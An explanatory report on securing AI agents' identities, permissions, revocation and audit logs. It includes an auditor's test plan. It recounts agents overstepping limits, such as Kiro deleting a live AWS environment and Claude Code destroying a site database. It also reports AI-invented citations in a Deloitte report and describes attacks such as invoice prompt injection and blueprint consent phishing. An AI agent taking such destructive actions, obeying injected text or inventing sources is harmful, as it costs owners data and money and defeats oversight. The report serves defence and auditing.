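The design of blueprints creates a different risk. Anyone who can add a credential to a blueprint can reach all its agent identities, even in other companies' directories, according to Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026). If a software supplier sells an invoice agent to 300 companies from one blueprint, a thief with the blueprint's credential could act as the agent in all 300. The Drift thieves, by contrast, needed a separate token for each customer. Giving every agent its own identity helps investigators tell agents apart, but it does little to limit the damage from a theft if the identities share a credential.

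In November Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) showed how an outside attacker might exploit this. The attacker persuades someone in the target company to approve a blueprint that the attacker controls, and the approval gives the attacker's agents a way into the company's cloud. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) describes the attack as a research demonstration. The method closely resembles that of the group UNC6040, which persuaded call-centre staff to approve malicious applications. Proofpoint says Agent ID has inherited many such weaknesses from Entra's model for ordinary applications.

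Companies can also undo the separation of identities by how they configure agents. SpecterOps' *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (2026) describes agents that use the identity of the employee who built them, no matter who calls them. If a finance director built the invoice agent this way, a trainee could use it to act with the director's permissions. This is another case of the confused deputy, and an attacker can exploit it without forging or stealing anything. SpecterOps sells a tool for finding such paths, but a company can test for the problem without it by calling each agent from an account with few permissions.

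### What the signatures do not prove

In the example of the two agents, an attacker could add a line with new bank details to invoice 4471. The invoice agent would pass the new account number to the payment agent along with the request. The authorisation server would issue token 3, and the finance system would pay €1,200 to the attacker. All the signatures would be valid, the amount would be within the limit, and the log would correctly name Ruth and both agents.

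The company could prevent this particular theft by adding the account number to the token, provided the number came from its supplier directory and not from the model. A signed chain proves that someone with the right key delegated certain authority, but not whether Ruth's request or a stranger's text led the agent to use it. Checks on individual tool calls, such as Progent's, have the same limitation when the rules allow a harmful call.

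Adding a field for the purpose of each action would not solve this by itself. NIST asks how an agent might convey its intent, and *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) lists "intent and mission" as a function separate from identity and authentication. But if the model fills in the field, an injected instruction can influence that too, and the server would then sign a false explanation.

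Stronger evidence would have to come from Ruth without passing through the model. European rules for many online payments require the customer's confirmation to apply to a specific amount and recipient. The finance system could similarly show her the firm's name, the account and the amount on her phone, and pay only if a key on the phone signs those details. Ruth would then have noticed the new account number if she had compared it with the old one, but the signature would not prove that she had.

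NIST warns that such requests add to approval fatigue, which attackers already exploit by flooding users with login prompts. As an alternative, it mentions having the user approve a "flight plan" for the whole task. Ruth would be interrupted less often, but she would be approving the payment before the agent had read the invoice, so the plan would have to limit who could be paid as well as what steps the agent could take.

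### Revocation during a running task

Suppose Ruth's manager revokes her access at 10:01. If the finance system checks only the signature and expiry time, it will accept token 3 for another four minutes. The delay can be much longer if the server gives every new token its own fifteen minutes. Exchanges at 10:14 and 10:28 would then produce a token valid until 10:43, although Ruth's original token expired at 10:15. To prevent this longer delay, the server should never let a new token outlast the one it came from, and should check at each exchange that Ruth still has access.

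The finance system can close the remaining gap by checking every token with the authorisation server before it pays. Payments then stop whenever that server is down. This dependency may be acceptable for large transfers but probably not for every file an agent reads. Revocation cannot undo a payment the bank has already made or remove an invoice from the text that the model is processing.

Short-lived tokens are harder to use for long tasks. An agent that reconciles accounts overnight has to renew its access while nobody is at work. If it uses a refresh token, the company has to protect another long-lived credential like those stolen from Drift. If the server requires Ruth to approve each renewal, the agent will stop until she is available.

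### Permissions that another company does not understand

Two companies can verify each other's signatures and still disagree about what a permission means. Ruth's company might use `max_amount` for the total including tax, while its bank applies the limit before tax. A payment of €1,400 including tax could then pass the bank's check even though Ruth's company set a limit of €1,200. If the bank does not recognise a restriction, it should refuse the payment, since ignoring the restriction would give the agent more authority than Ruth's company intended.

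MCP does not provide a common vocabulary for permissions. SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), a response to NIST from a maker of digital identity software, finds MCP's permissions under-specified. The same operation might be named `pay` in one tool and `payments:create` in another, and neither name shows whether it includes refunds. The problem should be smaller inside one company, where the same administrators can define the terms for every system. NIST's decision to start there is sensible, but it postpones much of the work needed for agents that trade with other companies.

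Even the names of the protocols are not settled. Flanagan found two independent proposals called AAuth. One is by Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, and the OpenID Foundation is now considering it. The other, by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White, extends OAuth. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, is also developing an AI Identity Management System based on its work on identities for running software.

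### Do agents need a new kind of identity?

NIST's August post argues for building on established standards. Many uses of agents fit existing ways of delegating access, and OAuth, SPIFFE and DPoP already allow short-lived tokens with narrow permissions that are hard to reuse if stolen. The post treats most problems with agents as old ones that companies have never properly fixed, such as shared passwords and keys left in files. NIST still wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the person or system operating it. A company could do this with ordinary software accounts, provided agents did not share them.

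Microsoft says agents need "purpose-built identity constructs". The practical reason is that administrators need to distinguish agents from software such as a payroll program. An agent may act alone in the morning and for a user in the afternoon, and a company may create hundreds of agents and abandon them within weeks. A special account type lets administrators list all the agents, require a sponsor for each and apply stricter rules to them. Ordinary accounts could have similar labels, but somebody would have to add them consistently.

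Several commenters on NIST's post want a more fundamental change. One, from the company Hushmesh, argues that an agent's identity is only as trustworthy as the organisation that runs it, including its staff, servers and keys. When agents from several companies work together, each company has to trust how all the others run theirs. Hushmesh wants cryptographic identifiers that would make this verifiable, and has been developing such a system for years. Another commenter objects that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access.

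The second objection is correct, but it applies equally to a new kind of identity. If Ruth's invoice agent had an Entra agent identity, an injected line in an invoice could mislead it just as easily. The new type of account also did not protect Microsoft's customers from weaknesses in the older accounts it was built on. The benefits so far are administrative and worthwhile for a company with hundreds of agents. A company with five could probably get most of them from five separate software accounts, a named person responsible for each, and tokens that identify both the agent and the employee it is working for.

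## What the cases share, and how they compare with hallucination and data leakage

In all five cases, someone treated a valid token, a matching email address or a normal-looking log as proof of something it did not prove. Only PocketOS and EchoLeak also involved a model doing something it should not have.

| Case | Assumption that failed | Attacker needed? | Model error needed? | Control that would have stopped it | Evidence left |
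|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | Whoever presents an agent's token is the agent | Yes | No | Accepting the token only from approved network addresses | Queries under Drift's identity from unfamiliar addresses |
| ServiceNow | Whoever supplies an employee's email address is that employee | Yes, but there is no known attack | No | A second factor when linking a chat user to an account | Actions under the victim's name; request logs kept for seven days by default |
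| PocketOS | A token created for one job can do only that job | No | Yes | A token unable to delete production data | The agent's conversation, including the command |
| EchoLeak | An agent uses an employee's files only for that employee | Yes, but there is no known attack | Yes | Keeping outside email out of Copilot's sources, or blocking the image request | Permitted file reads, possibly with no trace of the email |
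| Copilot audit log | The log lists every file the agent read | No | No | Logging each file when Copilot retrieves it | An entry for the conversation without the file's name |

The "yes" for EchoLeak is debatable. The UK's NCSC argues that language models cannot reliably distinguish instructions from data. If so, the model behaved normally, and the mistake was giving it access to both private files and emails from strangers at the same time.

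No control in the table would have stopped all five cases. A read-only token would have protected PocketOS's database, but the Drift thieves only needed read access. A second authentication factor would have stopped an impostor at ServiceNow but not EchoLeak, where the employee was genuine. A company that has fixed one of these weaknesses may therefore still have the others.

The consequences also differed. Railway restored PocketOS's database within days, but the customer records copied through Drift can't be made secret again. The gap in Copilot's log did no direct damage, but it could have hidden damage from any other cause.

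### The Kiro dispute

Amazon and the Financial Times disagree about whether an AI agent or a permission caused a December 2025 outage of AWS Cost Explorer, which shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. The newspaper published its account late on 19 February 2026, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

Four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* recounts that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of their operators and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers also did not need a second person's approval, which AWS normally required. A senior employee said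 the engineers had let the agent work "without intervention".

Amazon replied in a blog post on 20 February that the cause was user error, "not AI", specifically a misconfigured role. In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected", and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts unless users configure it differently. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the company called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence".

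Amazon replied that the outage affected one service in one of its 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. A statement to Reuters, carried by The Standard, identified the region as one of the two in mainland China. Quinn (2026) objects in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* that Cost Explorer went down for AWS's entire mainland China partition, so "one of 39" understates the outage. On either account, the outage affected a billing tool, and customers' own applications kept running.

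The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another assistant, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon first told the newspaper that this incident had not affected a "customer facing AWS service". Its blog post called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. These statements are compatible, and Amazon did not deny in any of them that an AI tool was involved.

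TechTarget notes that Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion, so the dispute is mainly about what caused it. Both accounts have weaknesses, since the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro to its cloud customers.

Amazon afterwards required peer review for production access and added staff training. The Decoder's criticism that these measures are hard to reconcile with the claim of simple user error is weak, because a second reviewer is a sensible response to a badly configured role, whoever was using it. The Stack more usefully points out that Amazon did not specify who counts as a "peer" or whether the rule covers an agent's access. If a second agent running the same model could approve the change, it might well repeat the first one's mistake.

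### A better model or a narrower role

With a better model and the same role, Kiro would probably have proposed a smaller repair, and Cost Explorer would have stayed up. But nobody would have noticed that the role was too broad, and a later mistake by the agent or an engineer could have deleted the same environment.

If Kiro had used the same model with a role that could not delete production resources, AWS would have refused the command. Kiro might have stopped, asked for help or tried another route, but it could not have deleted the environment in the way the newspaper described.

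Either change would probably have prevented the outage, so "not AI" is too strong. Amazon's explanation is more useful for preventing a repeat, because a narrower role would also stop an engineer who typed the wrong command or a thief with the engineer's credentials. The newspaper's account better explains why someone or something tried to delete a live environment.

Amazon also argued that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. The role would have given the same permissions to any tool or engineer using it, but it is less clear that the whole event would have unfolded the same way. If AWS normally required a second approval, an engineer making the change by hand might have faced a check that the agent's change avoided. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it did not publish error rates for agents and engineers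 doing comparable work.

Kiro requests authorisation by default, so either someone had configured it not to ask or an engineer approved the deletion. The phrase "without intervention" suggests that nobody was checking each step. If an engineer did approve it, a better model would still have helped, and so would a clearer description of what the command would destroy.

A separate identity for Kiro would not have been enough. On 1 December 2026 AWS announced identities for individual agents, mostly as a preview. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* quotes AWS's principle that an agent should have "no more access than the person it's working for". Kiro apparently satisfied that principle in December 2025, because its permissions matched the engineer's, but the engineer had too many. As KBY Technologies points out, an agent with its own identity and a broad role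 can still do everything that role allows.

A better model also helps less if the information it receives is wrong. Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, when it destroyed the live site, including a database with years of course data. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database*, traces the cause to a set-up mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from duplicates that were safe to delete. A more careful model might have asked before deleting anything, but one that trusted the set-up could have reasoned well and still deleted the wrong system. Grigorev, who recovered the data with help from AWS, said that letting the agent make the changes from start to finish had removed safety checks.

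### Wrong answers that need no access

An AI tool can cause an outage without having permission to change anything. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported on a series of failures at Amazon's retail website. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports four high-severity incidents in one week, one of which kept shoppers from checking out for six hours. An internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting where staff were to discuss it.

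Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. In the incident that involved AI tools, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that a tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon calls the cause "unrelated to AI" because its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The argument is the same as in the Kiro case, but here the engineer made the change. Limiting the engineer's permissions or correcting the wiki could therefore have prevented the incident, while removing all of the AI tool's write permissions would not have.

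The advice may not have been a hallucination in the usual sense, since the tool apparently drew on a real but outdated page. In a clearer example from Australia, invented references did harm without anyone misusing access to a computer system.

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to check the system behind the country's rules for welfare recipients, which include automated penalties, and report whether it was working as intended. Deloitte delivered its final report in July 2025, and the next month a journalist told the department that it cited works that did not exist. Letters released by the department list two such books, attributed to the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford, and one such article, attributed to Carolyn Adams. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title.

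The report also contained errors about a court case. In a second set of letters from the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, the journalist points out that Deloitte quoted a judge from paragraphs 25 and 26 of an order that has no such paragraphs. The report also misspelled the judge's name and, in three places, gave the citation for an unrelated migration dispute instead of the correct one.

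Deloitte told Australia's finance department that Deloitte staff had used generative AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations, and that the tools had probably contributed to the errors. The employment department complained that Deloitte had not disclosed this to it. It asked Deloitte to repay the final instalment of A$97,587.11, about 22% of the A$440,000 price reported by Newsday (2025), and Deloitte agreed.

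Deloitte corrected the report and said that its findings and recommendations were unaffected. That may be true of findings based on interviews or an examination of the computer system. Chris Rudge, the University of Sydney researcher who exposed the errors, considers the invented quotation more serious than the missing books, because the report in effect audited whether the department was obeying the law.

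Restricting access tokens would not have prevented the invented sources, because a chatbot with no tools can still invent a book. The harm comes when people rely on the result, so the useful control is to have someone look up each source. Three days before delivery, department staff sent Deloitte a list of twelve problems in the footnotes, all of them broken links or page numbers. After the journalist's enquiry, a reviewer went through the citations line by line and marked each as accurate or in need of review.

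The evidence was also much easier to obtain than in the five access cases, because the false references were in a published document, where an academic who knew the field could spot them. Checking whether a cited book exists does not require logs, though they would help to show how the reference got there.

### Two kinds of data leakage

People use "data leakage" for two problems that need different remedies. A language model can memorise passages from its training data and later reproduce them, and an agent can disclose data that it has just read through a tool. The recipient may see the same sentence in either case.

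Suppose Ruth's company trains a model on old supplier emails, and the model memorises a printing firm's bank details. A trainee with no access to the mailbox might get them by asking the right question, without any permission check, because nothing opens the original email. Revoking the agent's token would not help, because the details are now part of the model. The company would have to keep such details out of the training data, retrain the model or try to filter its answers.

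If the agent instead finds the bank details in the mailbox while working, the company has more control. It can withhold access to the mailbox, limit where the agent may send the text, or label the details as confidential. The mail system can also record that the agent opened the message. EchoLeak was a case of this kind, so better protection against memorisation would not have helped.

An investigator can often tell whether the model memorised the details in an answer or the agent read them from a source. The test is to remove the agent's access to the source and ask the same question in a new session. If the details still appear, the model may have memorised them, but the agent may also have kept them in a stored conversation or a copy of the file. If they disappear, the agent was probably reading them. The test is not conclusive, because a model may reproduce a memorised passage in response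 to one question and not another.

The Drift theft was neither kind of leakage, because no model ever put the stolen records into an answer.

### Comparing the two remedies by expected loss

A simple calculation shows when it pays to improve the model and when it pays to narrow its permissions:

*expected loss per task = p × H*

Here *p* is the chance that the agent takes a wrong action during a task, and *H* is the harm its permissions allow that action to do. Cutting either by the same factor has the same effect, so it is usually better to spend on whichever can be cut more for the same money.

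In a hypothetical example, a coding agent has a token that can delete a production database, and an invoice agent pays approved suppliers. A better model makes a fifth as many wrong actions in both jobs (an invented figure). Narrower permissions confine the coding agent to a test system, while the invoice agent gets a payment limit that prevents only the few largest errors.

| | Coding agent | Invoice agent |
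|---|---|---|
| Chance of a wrong action (*p*) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Harm allowed (*H*) | €100,000 | €500 |
| Expected loss now | €100 | €5 |
| With the better model | €20 | €1 |
| With narrower permissions | €1 (*H* falls to €1,000) | €4.50 (*H* falls to €450) |
| With both | €0.20 | €0.90 |

Narrowing permissions reduces risk far more for the coding agent, because its task does not require access to production. The better model reduces risk more for the invoice agent, because that agent can do most of its potential harm with the permission it needs to pay invoices.

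Narrow permissions can have little effect on an agent's usefulness if its work is mostly reading. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes how a team at Kiro uses an agent to investigate alarms. The agent has read-only access to AWS accounts, and 96.9% of its tool calls are reads. In one case it posted a diagnosis in under 14 minutes and left an engineer to decide what to do. The same access would not have suited the December 2025 task, which was to make changes.

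The formula leaves out stolen credentials, which were the only factor that mattered at Drift. If *q* is the chance that a thief misuses the agent's token during the same period, the expected loss is roughly *(p + q) × H*, provided both chances are small and the thief can do about as much harm as the agent. A better model reduces only *p*. Narrower permissions limit the harm that either the agent or a thief can do, which is a good reason to start with them when the task allows.

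Treating *p* as a constant also works poorly against attackers, because they can keep trying. If one malicious email in a hundred succeeds and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred emails succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. A model that looks safe in a single test may not be safe against an attacker who can send many emails.

Expected loss can mislead a small company too. A 1 in 100 chance of losing €1,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing €100,000 both have an expected loss of €10, but a firm that could not survive losing €100,000 should pay more to avoid the second. It can usually do so by limiting what the agent can reach or by making its actions reversible. At PocketOS, delayed deletion would have made the agent's action reversible without taking away any of its permissions.

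Companies can also cancel out the gains from a better model by using it more or giving it more authority. If a model makes a fifth as many errors but each can do ten times as much harm, the expected loss doubles. Engadget reports that Amazon's management set a goal of 80% weekly use for Kiro. Even if agents make no more mistakes per task than engineers do, giving them more tasks creates more chances for a mistake made under a broad role to cause an outage.

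Narrowing an agent's permissions cannot prevent harm from actions it should be allowed to take. The invoice agent can pay the right supplier for goods that never arrived, and Copilot can wrongly summarise a contract for someone entitled to read it. The formula barely applies to the Deloitte report, because *H* there depended on how much the government relied on the text. In such cases a company needs a more accurate model or a way to check or undo the result.

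### What the surveys can measure

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Of these, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data and other systems, while 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. The gap is plausible, because a company can know which systems an agent is connected to without recording each file it reads.

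The same survey found that 70% of respondents let AI take actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier. Most agreed that limiting AI's access matters more than predicting every threat. But only a quarter named defining an agent's permissions as one of their two main controls, the lowest share for any option. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio says that companies put off restricting a useful agent until they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes". Illumio sells products that limit which systems can communicate with each other, and may well have paid for the survey.

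The most quoted figure for tracing agents' actions is 28%, from a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association. The survey received 285 responses in September and October 2025. The identity company Strata paid for it and helped write the questions. The association describes the figure as the share of organisations that can reliably trace an agent's actions "to a human or system" across all environments, while Strata Identity (2026) says "a human sponsor". Under the association's wording, a company that traced a payment to a shared service account might count, even if it could not tell which employee had requested the payment. The share that can name a person could therefore be lower than 28%.

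Strata's summary also says that 44% "rely on" static API keys, but the association's figure includes organisations that only plan to use them. Both changes strengthen the case for the kind of product Strata sells.

Visibility figures vary so much that they seem to measure different things. IDM's *AI Agent Security Gaps Widen* describes research by the security company Rubrik, in which only 23% of more than 1,600 leaders claimed full visibility into their agents. Rubrik's researchers thought even that figure was too high. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 68% of respondents expressed high confidence in their visibility, but 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, so at least half of all respondents must have been in both groups. Those discoveries may have improved some companies' visibility, but confident companies still need an inventory of their agents.

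Reports of incidents are just as hard to compare. *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026) reports that 65% of the 418 respondents to a survey commissioned by Token Security had experienced an agent-related incident. Zorz gives a figure of three in four, but for an "issue or warning sign", which is a looser category. AAP reports 98% for a "disruptive agent-related incident", citing Economist Enterprise research supported by Rubrik. All of the roughly 800 respondents to that survey ran agents in live environments, which may explain part of the difference.

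None of these percentages shows which risk is greatest. Each is a share of organisations, so a company that once found an agent in the wrong folder can count the same as one that lost its customer database. A company with good logs may also report more incidents because it detects more of them than one with poor logs. The sponsors sell security products and have a reason to ask about problems those products address, though this does not make the answers false.

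Publicised incidents have a different bias. Security researchers look for flaws in well-known products and publish the striking ones. More than half of the companies known to have lost data through Drift were security vendors, which may be more willing than most to disclose a theft. A wrong figure in an internal memo rarely makes the news, so hallucinations could cause more total harm than stolen tokens with fewer publicised cases. Ranking the risks would require data on how many tasks agents perform, how often each kind of failure occurs and how much harm it does. Even for the Kiro outage, Amazon did not say in its public replies how long the outage lasted or which permissions the misconfigured role had.

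## How an auditor can test identities, permissions and logs

A company can learn more about its own agent from a week of testing than from any of these surveys. Suppose Ruth's company asks an auditor to check whether the invoice agent's accounts, permissions and logs work as everyone believes they do. The agent has its own identity and acts for Ruth and her colleagues with delegated permissions. The agent's software, the authorisation server and the finance system each keep a log. The company has a test copy of all three systems, with invented suppliers and no connection to a bank.

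NIST's guide to assessing security controls allows three methods: examining documents and settings, interviewing people, and testing the system. Assessors must choose a method to suit the objective rather than their own convenience, according to The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 2.4.2*. Reading a policy is convenient but shows only what somebody intended. Goli notes that a least-privilege policy does not prove that the agent had least privilege when an incident happened. The auditor should therefore use the agent's credentials, or make the agent act, wherever this is safe.

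### Finding every agent and credential

| Question | Evidence to obtain | What counts as failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the company know all its agents? | Token grants, cloud accounts and keys, network records | An agent or credential missing from the company's list | Agents that appear in none of these sources |
| Does somebody answer for each agent? | Approval record and an interview with the owner | The owner has left or cannot say what the agent does | Whether the owner would act quickly in an emergency |
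| Is any credential shared or dormant? | Sign-in logs, and dates of last use and replacement | Several programs use one credential, or a retired one still works | Stolen copies that nobody has used yet |

The auditor should build a list of agents before looking at the company's own list, which could influence where they search. The authorisation server and the administration pages of the email, file and finance services show which applications hold tokens, including those that a single employee approved. The cloud provider's records add service accounts, keys and agent identities. Network records show which machines connect to language-model providers or MCP servers. They can reveal an agent on an employee's laptop that uses a copied key and looks like ordinary software in the other records.

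Network records are most useful if all agents have to connect through one monitored gateway. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends such a gateway. The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but it may also apply to companies that deploy them. A gateway would still miss an agent that runs on a vendor's servers, as Drift did, so an auditor could find that agent only through its token grant.

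An auditor can use the overlap between two sources to estimate roughly how many agents are missing from both. For example, if token grants show 20 agents and network records show 15, with 10 in both, then the grants include two-thirds of the agents in the network records. If they also include two-thirds of all agents, the total is about 30. The two sources together contain 25, so about five are missing. This estimate assumes that appearing in one source does not make an agent more likely to appear in the other. In practice it often does, so the real number of missing agents is probably higher.

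The auditor then compares the combined list with the company's own list and interviews the owner of each agent. A name in the owner field is weak evidence of ownership, because software such as Entra can fill it in automatically. The evidence is stronger if the owner can explain, without preparation, what the agent is for, when it last ran and how to stop it.

To find shared credentials, the auditor searches the sign-in logs for any credential that two programs used, or that somebody used from two places at once. If people know a shared secret, the auditor also checks whether the company has replaced it since the most recent departure of someone who knew it. Leftover credentials exposed both Huntress and Zscaler, so an administrator also makes one harmless request with each credential that the company considers retired, and every request should fail.

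### Trying what the agent should not be able to do

| Question | Evidence to obtain | What counts as failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are the permissions broader than the work? | A list of granted permissions and a year's record of their use | A permission that nobody can justify | Whether the agent used the justified ones properly |
| Do the systems refuse forbidden actions? | The finance system's responses and log | A forbidden action succeeds, or only the model refuses it | Actions that nobody thought to try |
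| How quickly does revocation work? | Times of the revocation and of all later requests | A request accepted after the company's time limit | Systems and tasks outside the test |

Suppose the agent has five permissions. Over the past year it read invoices 5,900 times, made 4,100 payments and changed suppliers' bank details twice. It never added a supplier or deleted an invoice. The company should remove the two unused permissions unless the owner can explain why the agent needs them. Checking less than a year of activity could make a permission for year-end work look unnecessary.

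The two changes of bank details deserve more attention than the unused permissions. A tool that only looks for unused permissions would leave the permission to change bank details in place, but the agent may have used it because of a mistake or an injected instruction. The auditor should find out who asked for each change, then ask whether a person could make such rare changes instead.

Next the auditor tries forbidden actions in the test copy, sending each request directly with the agent's credential. If the auditor only asked the agent to do something forbidden and the model declined, nobody would learn whether the finance system would have refused. A few results might look like this:

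| Request | Expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pay approved invoice 4471, €1,200 | Accept | Accept |
| Pay invoice 4471 again | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pay invoice 4472, which no manager has approved | Refuse | Accept |
| Pay an approved invoice to an account outside the supplier directory | Refuse | Refuse |
| Pay an approved invoice for a trainee who may not make payments | Refuse | Refuse |

The third request fails the test. The auditor includes the first request because a test system that is broken or has an expired token would refuse everything, and its refusals would prove nothing.

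The auditor must also look for other credentials that the agent could use. At PocketOS, the agent did the damage with a different token from the one it was supposed to use. An administrator can list every file and setting that the agent's software can read, and search them for keys. The auditor then repeats the forbidden requests with each key found. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to expect agents to find and exploit misconfigurations frequently. They recommend having both people and AI systems attack the controls, but using AI systems only where actions outside the test could not harm critical systems. A test copy with no route to the bank should meet that condition.

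Results from the test copy apply to the live system only if both have the same permissions and software. The auditor can export the settings of both and compare them line by line. For any difference, the auditor needs either an explanation or a harmless test on the live system.

### Timing a revocation

An auditor can time a revocation by having the agent's software read a test invoice once a second while an administrator revokes the agent's access at 10:00:00. If the finance system last accepts a request at 10:14:31, revocation took 14 minutes and 31 seconds, accurate to about a second. Both times should come from the same clock, or from clocks the auditor has compared.

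The measured delay depends on when the administrator revokes access. Suppose tokens last 15 minutes and the finance system checks only the signature and expiry time. Revocation seems almost instant if it happens just before a token expires, but takes nearly 15 minutes to take effect if it happens just after the server issues one. If the administrator revokes access at a random moment, the delay averages seven and a half minutes. To measure the worst case, the auditor should have the administrator revoke access immediately after the agent receives a new token.

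The requests should continue after the first refusal, because if the finance system runs on several servers, one may refuse the token while another still accepts it because it is on a stored list. The test must outlast the longest token lifetime so that it also covers an attempt to renew access with a refresh token.

Tasks already under way when access is revoked need their own tests. The auditor can start a batch of forty test payments and revoke access after the tenth, with a separate payment scheduled for 18:00 and another already passed to the payment agent, which has its own token. The scheduled payment is the easiest to overlook, because the finance system may not check any token when it sends the money. Goli recommends a tested procedure that halts the agent, revokes its credentials and cancels queued actions. Of these steps, only cancelling queued actions would reliably stop the scheduled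 payment.

The auditor should measure how long the company takes to disable the agent in response to an attack, to disable Ruth's account when she leaves, and to withdraw only the agent's permission to act for her. SCIM, which Booth and colleagues list among the standards for NIST's project, can create, update and revoke identities across many systems. If the company uses it, the auditor checks each connected system separately, because a central page can show "disabled" even if the finance system has not received the change.

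No standard specifies an acceptable time, so the company must set its own limit before the test. One minute might be acceptable for payments, and fifteen minutes for reading a public price list.

### Checking the logs against known events

| Question | Evidence to obtain | What counts as failure | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every kind of action create an entry? | The auditor's own list of test actions | A missing entry or a wrong field | Kinds of action and routes outside the test |
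| Do the agent's record and the finance system's agree? | Both logs for the same month | A payment in only one log without an explanation | Actions missing from both |
| Can the company trace a payment to a person and a task? | A random sample from the finance system | A missing link, or a person who denies the request | Whether that person remembers correctly |
| Can the company retrieve old records? | One record near the end of its retention period | A missing, unreadable or late record | Other dates and systems |
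| Can the agent change its own history? | Attempts with the agent's credential | Any successful change, or no alert | What administrators can do |

For the first test, the auditor has the agent carry out about thirty actions and privately notes the exact time of each. The actions should include reads, payments, refused payments, a task that passes to the payment agent, and a change to the agent's settings. They should also include a summary without a link to its source, since Korman discovered the gap in Copilot's log while performing actions that should have created entries. After the vendor's documented delay, the auditor checks the log for every action.

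Varying the test reads matters more than increasing their number, because a thousand reads through one route will not reveal that the software never logs reads through another. The auditor should also repeat the test after software updates, because faults can return, as Knowles found with Copilot Studio.

Reconciliation covers real activity. Suppose that in one month the agent's log contains 342 payments and the finance system's log contains 345 under the agent's identity. The totals look close, but the auditor has to match individual payments by invoice and payment reference:

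| Where the payment appears | Number | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both logs | 339 | Normal payment, if the amounts and accounts agree |
| Only the agent's log | 3 | A request that the finance system refused or never received |
| Only the finance system's log | 6 | A logging fault, or somebody using the agent's token elsewhere |

The six are the most urgent. In the Drift theft, a comparison like this could have exposed the queries that Drift never made. The bank statement is a third record and would reveal a payment that both logs missed, but it would not help with files the agent only read.

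To trace a sample of payments, the auditor starts with the finance system and works backwards to the token, the tool call and the request, then asks Ruth whether she made it. Starting with the agent's log would miss any payment that the agent's software had failed to record. If Ruth knows nothing about a payment under her name, the log entry may show the right account but not the person who used it, as it would have after an attack on ServiceNow. The auditor should also test a smaller, separate set of refused requests. Surapani and colleagues provide a good model for this test by following one denied call from a person's instruction to the audit record.

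If a company keeps metadata for twelve months and the text of prompts for 90 days, the auditor can test retrieval by picking an eleven-month-old payment from the accounts and timing how long the staff take to produce its metadata. The staff should also be able to decrypt a prompt from 80 days ago, but not produce one from 100 days ago. If they can produce the older prompt, the company is keeping personal data longer than it has promised, unless a legal hold covers that prompt.

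Finally, the auditor uses the agent's credential to try to edit and delete a test entry, shorten the retention period, switch off logging and send the log somewhere else. The auditor also checks whether the agent can grant itself a role that has these rights. Each attempt should fail and alert somebody. If the company stores hashes of its log with an outside service, the auditor can recompute the hash chain from the log and compare it with the stored hashes.

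### How many payments to sample

Suppose the auditor traces *n* randomly chosen payments and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, one payment passes with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* pass with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this must be no more than 5% at the failure rate that the auditor wants to rule out:

*(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)*

For a rate of 5%, the formula gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 payments. For a rate of 1% it gives 298.1, so the auditor needs 299. Dividing 3 by the sample size gives nearly the same limits without a calculator.

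"95% confidence" means that if 5% or more of payments could not be traced, a sample of 59 would contain no failures at most about one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 5%, because that chance would also depend on what the auditor knew beforehand.

If the auditor finds one failure in 59 payments, they can only say, at the same confidence, that the failure rate is below about 7.8%. To support a rate below 5% while allowing for one failure, the auditor needs 93 payments, and to support a rate below 1%, 473. The auditor must choose the larger sample in advance, because adding 34 payments after finding one failure in the first 59 gives a bad system a second chance to pass. If the true rate is 5%, this raises the chance of wrongly passing the system from just under 5% to about 7.5%.

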